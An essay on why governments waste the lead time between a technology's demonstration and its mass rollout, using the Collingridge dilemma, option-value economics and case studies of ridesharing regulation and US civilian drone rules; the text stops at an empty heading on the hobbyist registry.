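# Why governments squander the time between a technology's demonstration and its mass rollout

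## Lead time and how to judge whether it was wasted

In technology policy, lead time is the interval between the first public evidence that a technology can do something that will later need governing and the point when so many people or institutions use it that its adoption is hard to reverse. Governments often have years to study the technology, draft rules and hire people to enforce them, but many begin only when the interval is nearly over. Scholars of law, economics and science policy disagree about how often this delay is a mistake, because early rules can miss their target and some feared harms never arrive, but an industry can grow too big to change before late rules take effect.

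### What to measure

Two dates fix the lead time. Technical demonstration is the first public or official evidence that a technology can do the thing that will later need governing. Mass rollout is the point at which ordinary users or institutions have adopted it so widely that reversing it is costly. Neither date is as crisp as it sounds. A demonstration has to show the capability that causes the trouble: the first motor car proved that cars run, which told nobody much about the air in a city with a million of them. Rollout is gradual, so a range of years is usually more honest than a single one, and a verdict that flips when the date moves by twelve months isn't worth much. (For AI, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls a close relative of lead time the "adaptation buffer": the time between a capability appearing in the best models and its becoming widely available.)

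Response time is the time a government needs to notice a development, decide on a rule and put it into effect. Noticing ends when officials start treating the development as something they may have to act on. Deciding ends with a binding choice, which may be to leave the law unchanged. Implementing ends when the rule is operating with the staff and standards it needs.

Crypto-assets, which are not among the seven cases, show how the stages can differ in length. Bitcoin began running in 2009. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) recounts that regulators around the world thought the underlying ledger technology too immature to need rules until 2017, when a boom in initial coin offerings (public sales of newly issued digital tokens) changed their minds. The European Union adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation in 2023, and most of it applied from the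 end of 2024. On that rough count, noticing took eight years, deciding took six, and implementing took less than two.

Whether a government deserves blame for a delay depends on how long it needed to respond, not how long it took. By the test applied in every case here, a government squanders lead time when it could have responded within that time and when what it learned by waiting was worth less than the harm or entrenchment that waiting allowed.

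The best evidence that a government could have responded in time is another government that dealt with the same technology faster, or the same government's speed on a comparable problem. If no response could have fitted into the lead time, the fault lies in slow government processes rather than indecisive officials. Whether waiting was a bad decision depends on the odds as officials could have seen them at the time, because a government can ignore a serious risk and get lucky, or wait for good reasons and still be hurt.

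### The Collingridge dilemma

The second half of the test is hard because knowledge of a technology's harms tends to come after the technology has become difficult to control. The standard statement of this problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, avoiding a technology's harms requires someone to know that they exist or will come, and someone to be able to change the technology. Change is easy early on, when this knowledge is missing, but by the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the lead in petrol or the effect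 on social life. Decades later these effects were obvious but very hard to change.

The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the lack of early knowledge to the way a young technology keeps changing, with effects that appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. The later rigidity comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the new one, so changing it means changing them too. Governments can cause entrenchment through their own planning. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe his example of the "hedging circle" in energy planning, where planners build generously in case demand rises, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting rise in demand makes the original forecast look correct.

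Collingridge also proposed a way out of the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. He thought early prediction hopeless and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply and cost little to undo. He called the expense of applying a remedy the "control cost", and when nobody could know it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. This suggests that a government facing a new technology should make small, reversible rules rather than choose between no rules and one comprehensive statute.

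Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct takes resources, and that early on nobody can tell how much to commit. If no one in 1908 could foresee polluted air, no one could have budgeted for monitoring it. The objection is sound, but Croy's own answer to it, that ignorance comes in degrees, is more useful for judging governments. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because by 1990 people had lived with cars for most of a century. Several of the seven technologies are more like the electric car, since officials already knew what unlicensed taxis, aircraft in the wrong airspace and broken ciphers could do. When a technology has a near relative like that, "we could not have known" is a weak defence, and the government has to explain what else the waiting was for.

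### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would trouble even a government that could legislate overnight, and real governments are also slow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, named this the pacing problem, which became the subtitle of the 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) repeats Marchant's definition, that science and technology advance faster than law and ethical review can respond, and that the gap keeps widening. This matters for the first half of the test, whether a response could have fitted into the lead time.

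Part of the lag is procedural. Legislatures take up few issues in a session, US agencies must build an analytical record that can survive a lawsuit, and courts move slowly by design. Another part arises because nobody is responsible for some of the issues. Marchant explained in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that regulators traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise issues of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside those mandates. Part of the lag also comes from companies holding facts that governments lack, which is a different problem from the ignorance Collingridge described. Chatham House gives the example of social media firms' ranking algorithms, which neither governments nor outside researchers could properly inspect.

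A legislature that is slow to write a rule is also slow to repair one, so governments that act early risk keeping a flawed rule for decades. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon found that a large share of chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could do that. Congress did so in 1996, and only for pesticide residues.

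The pacing problem has a weakness as a diagnosis because it counts every gap between technology and law as a failure. Some gaps close on their own when the technology fails, and in others existing law already covers the new technology. Judging whether a gap was harmful requires comparing it with the alternative.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise account of why delay can be worthwhile. The OECD, the intergovernmental body for mostly rich economies, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Arrow and Fisher and one by Henry. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a real prospect of learning more.

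Laws meet the irreversibility condition better than one might think. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* points out that governments rarely repeal regulations, and that an industry remains exposed to further regulation even after a law changes.

But harm can be irreversible too, and the two effects push in opposite directions. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, works this out for pollution. A policy that forces firms to scrap machinery has sunk costs, which argues for holding off until more is known. Damage that nobody can undo argues for acting sooner than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. In his basic model, where the policy ends emissions for good and its cost is wholly sunk, the government should act only once the social cost of pollution reaches the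 ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number above one that shrinks as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no trend in the social cost and a volatility of 20 per cent a year, $\gamma$ comes out at 2. The harm must then be twice as bad as the usual threshold before action pays. That is a large premium on patience, and it comes from uncertainty alone.

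Suppose a rule causes a loss of 20, counting everything people lose by having the technology later or in a weaker form. Without a rule, there is a 0.3 chance of harm worth 100. A rule adopted now prevents all of that harm. If the government waits, it finds out whether the harm is real and adopts the rule only if it is, but the late rule prevents only part of the harm.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
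| Act now | 20 |
| Never act | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Wait; the late rule prevents half the harm | 0.3 × (20 + 50) = 21 |
| Wait; the late rule prevents four fifths | 0.3 × (20 + 20) = 12 |

The risk and the price of the rule are the same in every row. What moves the answer from "act now" to "wait" is how much harm the government can still prevent later, and the two options break even when a late rule stops about 53 per cent of it. In general, with $p$ the chance of harm, $C$ the cost of the rule, $H$ the harm and $s$ the share a late rule prevents, waiting wins when

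$$(1-p)\,C > p\,H\,(1-s).$$

The left side is the money saved in cases where the scare was false, and the right side is the damage that isn't prevented in cases where it was real.

The example is a little too favorable to both options. It assumes that the early rule works, though people know the least when they write an early rule. If that rule stops only half the harm, acting now costs 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35, which is worse than never acting. The example also assumes that the late rule costs no more than the early one, which entrenchment makes unlikely. If the late rule costs 50 and stops four fifths of the harm, waiting costs 21 again. Nobody has numbers this clean for ridesharing or language models, but the formula shows which facts to look for, including $s$, the one people debating timing most often leave out.

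### The case for permissionless innovation

Many people think governments act too early more often than too late. The fullest popular statement of that view is *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), which Adam Thierer wrote at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer argues that inventors generally should not need official approval before they release something new, and that anyone who wants a restriction in advance should have to prove serious harm.

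His main reason is that the costs of precaution are invisible, because nobody sees the services that never launched or the prices that never fell. In the example above, his argument implies that the true $C$ is higher than regulators believe. If $C$ is 40, waiting costs 27 and acting now costs 40, even if the late rule stops only half the harm. He adds that people learn by trying things, and that they usually adapt through new habits, social pressure and existing law, especially the common law, without a new statute. Economists of innovation have mostly shared the underlying worry. Gans (2024) notes that they usually worry that adoption comes too slowly, and that the recent calls to pause AI reverse this concern.

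Thierer accepts precaution where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He gives uranium and bazookas as easy examples, and treats human cloning and genetic experiments as harder cases that deserve unusual care. Most of these conditions fit the formula, with probability as $p$, catastrophe as a large $H$ and irreversibility as a low $s$, but immediacy does not. A distant harm can still require action today if the response takes longer than the lead time, as with replacing the world's encryption. Waiting until the harm was immediate would leave too little time to finish that work.

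Thierer's case for permissionless innovation is about when to restrict a technology, so it doesn't justify governments' failure to do the studying, measuring and drafting they could do while the technology stays legal. An agency that leaves a technology alone follows his advice whether or not it watches closely, but it gets option value only if it is learning.

### Preparing without deciding

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to make use of lead time. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread across society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight about possible futures, engagement with the public, and integration of such thinking into scientific work. His main case is the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, and he answers critics who say that nanotechnology was too indistinct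 to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that anticipatory governance shares the hubris of the science it is meant to steer. The first two criticisms are serious. Foresight about a vaguely defined technology can take years of effort without producing anything an official could use.

In *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, calls for building foresight into policymaking, with a feedback system to check policies against expectations and an institutional culture open to unwelcome news. He observed that the US intelligence community's long-range forecasts drew on hundreds of scholars but seemed to have little effect on officials in the executive branch. More forecasting would not fix this failure to connect forecasts to decisions. The OECD's later framework also relies on building foresight into decisions,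 and Ahern describes the intended pace as "timely but not hasty".

Suppose a government that would otherwise wait spends 3 on monitoring, legal groundwork and a draft rule, and this raises $s$, the share of harm that a late rule prevents, from half to four fifths. Its expected cost is 3 + 12 = 15, compared with 20 for acting now and 21 for waiting unprepared. Preparation would still be the best choice as long as it cost less than 8. Whether real preparation raises $s$ by that much is an empirical question, and the cases provide evidence on it.

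A government can also slow a technology down without stopping it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual at first and speed up later. In the model, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments, by default, update their rules for emerging technologies as evidence arrives. Both ideas require governments to revise their rules on schedule, and the food-additive case gives some reason to doubt that they can.

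AI presents Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timescale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with more than a hundred experts under a mandate from the governments that met at the Bletchley summit, calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

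### Seven cases and their limits

Four of the seven cases are familiar technologies with a long enough history to judge: ridesharing, civilian drones, embryo research and gene editing, and facial recognition. They differ in whether the law first allowed or banned the activity, and in which level of government could act. The fifth is the replacement of today's encryption before quantum computers can break it, included because governments began preparing before such computers existed. The last two are general-purpose language models and the hacking ability that AI systems showed in 2026.

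The seven cases aren't a fair sample, so they can't show how often governments waste lead time. Most of these technologies became well known partly because they caused trouble, while those that officials sensibly ignored and that then faded left little record. The cases also can't settle which cause matters most, because law, institutions, money and public attention all vary at once and there are nearly as many candidate explanations as cases. The governments are mostly American, British, European and Chinese. The 2026 hacking case is too recent to tell how much harm, if any, is still to come.

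Comparisons between governments can support modest conclusions. When two governments faced the same technology at about the same time, the difference between their responses is evidence of what was feasible. A single government that responded in time is enough to disprove the claim that none could have.

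## Ridesharing and the rules that followed it

In ridesharing, a phone app matches a passenger with a nearby driver, sets the fare and collects the payment. The word used to mean carpooling, but companies such as Uber and Lyft applied it to trips that drivers make only because a passenger pays. Cities had regulated taxis for more than 300 years by then, so officials knew what could go wrong when people paid strangers to drive them. They mostly argued about whether the old rules covered the new companies and who should enforce them.

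### California's thirteen months

Uber began service in San Francisco in June 2010, offering iPhone users a ride in a limousine or town car. Within months, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which regulates the city's taxis, sent it cease-and-desist letters. According to VentureBeat, their main complaints were that Uber had no carrier permit and charged by the mile. Uber dropped "Cab" from its original name, UberCab, and kept operating. Its chief executive answered that the drivers already held state licences, which was a fair point at the time. The 2010 launch showed that an app could dispatch professional drivers, but not yet that it could let ordinary car owners work as drivers.

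In 2012, Lyft and SideCar began connecting passengers with ordinary people driving their own cars. In August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered both companies to stop. Reason's *California Targets Taxi Alternatives for Shut-Down* quoted the agency's top lawyer, who worried that a driver's insurer might refuse to pay after an accident. Both companies kept operating. On 14 November, CPUC (2012) announced fines of $20,000 each for Lyft, SideCar and Uber for violations that included having no proof of liability insurance on file and failing to test drivers for drugs.

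The agency changed course within weeks. It opened a rulemaking on 20 December 2012. At the end of January it suspended Uber's fine and let the company operate until the new rules were ready (CPUC 2013). In return, Uber agreed to show proof of insurance and to check drivers' criminal and driving records. The agency also settled with Lyft and SideCar.

San Francisco's regulator, the SFMTA, thought this was a mistake. Its *Reply Comments to Order Instituting Rulemaking* (February 2013) called the settlements a "weakened halfway form" of limousine regulation. Under California law, passengers had to book limousines in advance and limousines could not use meters, while taxis could pick people up on the street and had to use meters. The city's lawyers argued that the apps had erased both distinctions, because tapping a phone was a better way of hailing a cab and calculating a fare by GPS amounted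 to using an uncertified meter. They also warned officials that unlimited numbers of private cars would add to congestion at peak hours, and that the taxi trade might collapse, ending the roughly 300,000 trips a year it provided for disabled passengers in San Francisco.

The state published its response on 19 September 2013. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013; Decision 13-09-045) created a new legal category, the "transportation network company", for any organisation that uses an app or online platform to connect paying passengers with drivers in their own cars. Each company needed a state permit, though its drivers did not. CPUC (2013) listed 28 rules, including background checks, driver training, a 19-point car inspection and at least $1 million of insurance per incident.

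The whole response took thirteen months from the August 2012 orders, including nine for the rulemaking. That is fast for a regulator, and the resulting rules were better than the stopgap settlements. For example, they required car inspections, which the settlements hadn't, and set a higher insurance minimum than the $750,000 the state required of small limousine operators. But on drugs and alcohol, the agency kept the settlements' lighter approach, a zero-tolerance policy instead of the testing programme that limousine firms had to run.

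The insurance rule had a flaw that showed up almost immediately. It covered drivers who were carrying a passenger or on the way to one, but did not mention drivers who had the app open and were waiting for a request. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver who was waiting for a request struck and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco, and Uber denied liability. The legislature extended the insurance requirement to waiting drivers the next year. Collingridge would have seen this as the kind of rule he wanted, because its mistakes were easy to correct, although in this case a child's death exposed the mistake.

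California had less success learning from the companies' own data. The 2013 decision required them to report annually on where drivers accepted or refused rides, how often disabled passengers got a suitable car, and which drivers had caused problems. The first reports were due in September 2014, but Uber's California subsidiary left out much of the required data and didn't fully comply until August 2015. The CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) imposed a fine of about $7.6 million. The delay mattered because a regulator that allows a new service in order to learn about it needs the data while it can still change the rules.

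### Delay as a business plan

A company can benefit from a slow government, and it can also plan around one. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) name this practice and define it as entering a line of business where changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, but Uber entered one whose legality was doubtful at best and then worked to change the law.

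In Barry and Pollman's account, the company starts by finding or inventing a legal grey area. It can always argue that legislators weren't thinking of smartphone apps when they wrote the taxi code, which is true but proves less than it seems to. It then tries to become "too big to ban". Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was paying for part of its customers' rides, which makes little sense as ordinary business unless each new rider is also a voter who will complain when the service disappears. When regulators do act, the company calls on those riders. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to complain. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

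Uber won in Virginia without a new statute. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce the old law is as useful to the company as a new one. This helps explain why California's settlements mattered. The companies most needed time to grow without legal risk, and the settlements gave them that time before the state had set any of the rules.

The strategy exploits the weakest assumption in the case for waiting, that a late rule will still work without undue difficulty or expense. A company that grows as fast as it can, and organises its users as it grows, is deliberately making a late rule harder and more expensive to impose. Entrenchment in Collingridge's sense is usually a side effect of success, but it is one of a regulatory entrepreneur's goals.

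The strategy may still benefit the public. Taxi rules in many cities limited the number of cabs, which protected a small organised trade at the expense of scattered riders, and Barry and Pollman think companies like Uber can break up such arrangements. They also think these companies will pursue whatever suits their shareholders, and that the overall effect is to make government more responsive to business.

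In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) describe a pattern in which a new entrant successfully disregards the existing rules, and politicians then leave those rules in place but write separate ones for the newcomer. California fits this pattern well, with taxis under city rules and Uber under lighter state ones. The idea that technology simply outran the law does not explain this well, because California ordered the companies to stop in August 2012 and then decided not to hold them to it. Dubal, in *Rule-Making as Structural Violence*, writes more harshly that between 2012 and 2014 policymakers refused to enforce the taxi laws they had.

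### New York's two caps

New York City tried to limit ridesharing twice, and comparing the two attempts shows the effect of three years of growth. Uber arrived in 2011. By July 2015 the city had more than 63,000 for-hire vehicles, about 20,000 of them connected to Uber, according to Post & Parcel's *New York City drops Uber cap plans*. Lemire's *Battle between NY mayor, Uber heats up on eve of vote* (2015) put Uber's fleet at 25,000, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis. The two Uber counts were published in the same month but differ by about 5,000, which suggests that the public debate had little reliable data to draw on.

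Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill that would have held Uber's growth to 1 per cent, or 200 to 250 more cars, during a year-long traffic study. Uber responded by offering free rides to a protest at City Hall, and its users sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait and then sent them to a petition. Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with Uber. On 22 July, the night before the council was due to vote, the mayor gave up the cap in exchange for a four-month study, as WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* (2015) reported, and Uber agreed to supply data for it.

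In the study it published in January 2016, the city blamed slower traffic mainly on freight, construction and population growth. On that evidence, a cap in 2015 would have stopped a popular service from growing in order to fix a problem caused mainly by other things. The city's mistake was to treat the finding as final. A study of 20,000 cars is weak evidence about the effects of 80,000, and the city could have set a fleet size or traffic speed at which the council would reconsider a cap.

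By 2018 app-based services had about 80,000 vehicles in New York City and were completing some 17 million rides a month, according to TravelPulse's *NYC Places Cap on Ride-Hailing Vehicles*. That is about seven rides a day per car. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* reported that Uber and Lyft drivers had no passenger for about 45 per cent of their time on the road. The council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire licences for twelve months, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. The New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) also required the city's taxi commission to report every three months during the freeze.

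Uber had mobilised drivers against the cap three years earlier, and the new package promised them a minimum pay rule that would raise their take-home pay by about 20 per cent, or more than $6,000 a year (New York City Mayor's Office, 2018). New Yorkers could also now see the cars for themselves, so the mayor was no longer arguing from a forecast.

But a freeze on new licences doesn't remove cars already on the road. The 2015 bill would have held Uber near 20,000 or 25,000 vehicles during the study, while the 2018 law left about 80,000 on the streets. The later figure covers all the apps, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but Uber was by far the largest. In the earlier formula, the share of the harm that the rule could still prevent had fallen sharply.

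### States overrule cities

New York could act because its own commission licensed the cars. Many American cities lost that power through preemption, in which a higher government takes away a lower one's power to regulate. Ridesharing companies sought preemption because one state legislature is easier to win over than dozens of city councils.

Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for drivers, and in May 2016 its voters refused to replace that rule with one Uber and Lyft preferred. Both companies left. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rule with a statewide law that did not require fingerprints, and they came back. California also took control away from its cities, with much less public conflict. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) classified ridesharing companies as a subclass of limousine carriers, which made them a state responsibility. San Francisco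 therefore could not limit the number of cars, however accurate its warnings about traffic turned out to be. The CPUC had a duty to protect passengers' safety, but nobody with power over the fleet had a comparable duty to keep the city's traffic moving.

Most cities had put up little resistance to ridesharing companies. In a study of 40 US cities, 31 accepted them. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, attributes much of this to competition between jurisdictions. Mayors did not want to look hostile to technology when other cities had already accepted the companies, and state legislatures sometimes intervened when a city refused.

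### Germany and Sweden

Thelen mainly tries to explain why rich democracies responded so differently to Uber. Germany had taxi rules much like America's, with city permits and limits on the number of cabs. Uber started there in January 2013 with a luxury service that bothered nobody. In April 2014 it launched UberPop, the European version of its cheap service with unlicensed drivers, and taxi companies went to court at once. Hamburg issued an injunction within days of Uber's arrival there in July, a court ordered a nationwide halt in September, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

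The final ruling came less than a year after the cheap service launched. Thelen attributes the difference to the German taxi firms' national associations, which could fight one case for the whole country, so Uber could not defeat cities one by one. Because the fight took place in court, the question was whether Uber was breaking the law, which it was. Drivers were scarce, passengers faced long waits, and the company never built the mass of loyal users that frightened American politicians.

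Sweden, by contrast, had deregulated taxis in 1990, with no limit on numbers and no fixed prices, so officials treated Uber as one more taxi operator. The problem was tax, because Swedish taximeters record what drivers earn, but Uber's payments went through the Netherlands, where the Swedish tax agency couldn't see them. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials joined forces, and undercover checks led to the conviction of 21 drivers. UberPop closed in May 2016. The government let Uber continue with licensed drivers and began work on a new category of taxi that could send income data straight from the app.

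Thelen supports the explanation with a count of 631 newspaper articles. The taxi industry appears in 58 per cent of the German articles and 23 per cent of the American ones. Tax authorities appear in 28 per cent of the Swedish articles but aren't in the top five in Germany or the United States. Newspapers are an imperfect guide to why governments act, but the legal record also supports the explanation.

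Germany's response shows that a government could respond to ridesharing in time, though not that Germany chose well. The head of the country's cartel office welcomed Uber and suggested reforming the taxi market, and a government advisory board on competition warned against overregulation. By 2018, Uber's only service in Berlin was an app for calling ordinary taxis. Sweden is the more useful model for officials who want the service without the lost revenue, because it identified a specific problem and changed the rules to fix it. It also had an advantage few cities share, having abolished fixed taxi numbers two decades earlier.

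### What riders gained and what cities paid

Whether the American delay was worth it depends partly on how good the service was. Telephone dispatch was poor. Competition Policy International's *Whither Uber* (2016) describes dispatchers who had little idea where their drivers were, sent cars from far away, and were accused of taking kickbacks for airport trips.

*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn, Hall and colleagues, 2016) estimates what the improvement was worth to riders. Uber rounded its price multiplier, so riders in nearly identical conditions sometimes saw different prices. The economists used almost 50 million observations to measure how many people turned down a ride when the price jumped. They estimated that for each dollar spent on UberX, riders got about $1.60 of value beyond what they paid, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. Uber supplied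 the data and employed one of the economists, but the method is strong.

Congestion is the best-documented harm. Erhardt, Roy, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, collected data on Uber and Lyft cars in San Francisco from the companies' apps and fed it into a traffic model. The hours that drivers lost to delay on weekdays rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, compared with the 22 per cent the model predicted without ridesharing cars. The 22 per cent figure is less certain because it is a model's estimate, but the result fits the city's lawyers' warning in 2013 that ridesharing would worsen congestion.

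Traffic deaths could outweigh ridesharing's other effects, but researchers disagree about whether ridesharing raised or lowered them. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience*, compared cities before and after ridesharing arrived and found about 3 per cent more traffic deaths afterwards. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, used Uber's ride counts for each neighbourhood and concluded that ridesharing had cut total US traffic deaths by 4 per cent, mostly at night and at weekends.

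About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015, and US transport officials valued a life saved at between $9 million and $10 million. At that value, a 3 per cent rise in deaths would cost roughly $10 billion a year, more than the whole estimated gain to riders, while a 4 per cent fall would add around $13 billion to that gain. Anderson and Davis have the better measure of Uber use. They found that whether Uber operated in a place explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much people used it, which is a serious problem for any study that relies on arrival dates. The evidence therefore leans towards fewer deaths, though their data also came from Uber.

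People who had relied on the old rules bore some of the costs. The price of a New York taxi medallion, the transferable permit that lets a cab pick up passengers, fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 two years later. That value had come at riders' expense, through higher fares and scarcer cabs, so its loss was not all waste. But the owners had bought a permit that the city issued and then stopped protecting.

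Riders could have had most of the same benefits with rules in place. California's insurance and inspection requirements did not stop the service, and limits on fleet size would have made some riders wait longer but still let them use the app. The benefits are therefore a good argument against a German-style ban, but a much weaker one against an early limit on the number of cars in crowded city centres. California used its lead time reasonably well to address passenger safety, but American governments mostly wasted the time they had to deal with congestion. New York was a partial exception because it had a defensible reason to wait in 2015, though it had no good plan for what to monitor afterwards.

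### Drivers and labour law

The rules on drivers' work have been the slowest to arrive. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to the minimum wage and cannot form a union under federal labour law. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, call Uber the easiest case for regulation because it controls its drivers' work so closely, yet they found that very little had been done. Drivers work alone and rarely organise, so unions, lawyers bringing lawsuits, and sometimes Uber itself speak for them, each with their own interests. The lawsuits moved the issue into court, where it stayed for years while the companies grew.

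Governments learned little by waiting to classify drivers, since courts have been deciding who counts as an employee for about a century. The strongest argument for caution is that many drivers like choosing their own hours, and some use the work to fill gaps in another income. A rule built around full-time jobs could make this harder. By the time California acted, the existing arrangement was entrenched. In 2019 its legislature passed a law that would have made most drivers employees. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other platforms spent about $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that kept drivers as contractors with some limited benefits, and voters approved it.

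The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the company directs and controls the work. The company can challenge the presumption, but it has to prove its case. The directive also requires that a human, not an algorithm, make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, fifteen years after Uber first opened outside the United States. They still have considerable discretion, because each country's law determines what counts as direction and control.

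In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193, on work in the platform economy. It binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States, where ridesharing began, has ratified fewer than twenty of the 192 earlier conventions.

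## Civilian drones and missed deadlines in the United States

Unlike ridesharing companies, which launched before the law caught up, commercial drone operators in the United States had to wait for permission. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, flown by a person on the ground or by a computer along a programmed route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs and regulates US airspace, treated commercial drone flights as illegal unless it had approved them. In February 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to open the airspace to civilian drones by a fixed date. The order came almost a year before the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Phantom, the camera drone that made the hobby popular, but the FAA still missed the deadline.

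### The 2012 deadline

President Obama signed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act on 14 February 2012. Brookings (2012) called its drone provisions "bold and controversial". The act required the FAA to plan for the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace "as soon as practicable, but not later than September 30, 2015". It set 17 drone requirements, including six test sites and a final rule for small drones (under 55 pounds, or 25 kg) by August 2014.

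The FAA missed its first deadline within six months, failing to set up the test-site programme by 12 August 2012. Magnuson (2012) reported in *FAA misses first unmanned Aviation deadline* that the agency's acting head had promised five days earlier to meet its goals. In September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, warned that the FAA could miss more deadlines. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012) also found that the obstacles it had listed in 2008 remained. Drones could not sense and avoid other aircraft as a human pilot does, and their control links were vulnerable.

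The Transportation Department's Inspector General predicted fifteen months ahead that the FAA would miss its final deadline. The office's report, *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), found that the FAA had completed nine of the 17 requirements, most of them late. An advisory committee had worked on performance standards for more than nine years without reaching consensus. The FAA's new drone office had lost six people and needed twenty more, and it took well over a year to agree on its division of labour with the air traffic staff. The agency blamed automatic spending cuts and a three-week government shutdown, according to the Associated Press' *Drone access to US skies faces significant hurdles* (2014). Those disruptions can explain only months of the delay, which lasted years.

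The test sites show how little an early law achieves without funding. Congress ordered six sites but gave them no federal money, and FAA officials thought the law might bar them from directing research the agency did not fund. The first site opened in April 2014, fourteen months late. By March 2015, five sites had hosted just over 195 flights in total, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Operators told the auditors that companies gained little by using the sites because they needed much the same approvals there as anywhere else.

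When the 2015 deadline passed, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quoted an FAA spokesperson saying that integration would have to proceed "on an incremental basis". That was fair. Full integration required a reliable collision-avoidance system, which no law could produce by a given date, so the FAA could not have met that deadline. But the act also covered a much easier job, letting small drones fly low and within sight of their operators. The FAA could have written rules for those flights in the time it had. GAO noted that Canada had had drone regulations since 1996 and Australia since 2002.

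### Section 333 and the queue for permission

Section 333 of the act let the government approve low-risk drone flights before it had finished any general rules. The FAA did not grant its first six exemptions, to film and television companies, until September 2014, 31 months after the act became law. By late March 2015 it had granted 69, and 771 petitions were waiting, according to Aviation Week. That month the FAA gave exempt operators blanket clearance to fly small drones below 200 feet and simplified its review of petitions. By 9 June it had granted 548 exemptions. Drones had not become safer in those ten weeks, so the earlier delays were caused by procedure.

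A trade association's analysis of the first 3,136 exemptions found that 2,557 covered aerial photography, General Aviation News (2016) reported. When four fifths of applicants want the same low-risk permission, reviewing each one separately adds little safety. Companies waited months for approval, and the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541 grants. The Inspector General then found that the FAA had not confirmed that recipients understood or followed the conditions, as AIN (2016) reported, so the safety review largely ended once the FAA issued the paperwork.

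### The hobbyist registry

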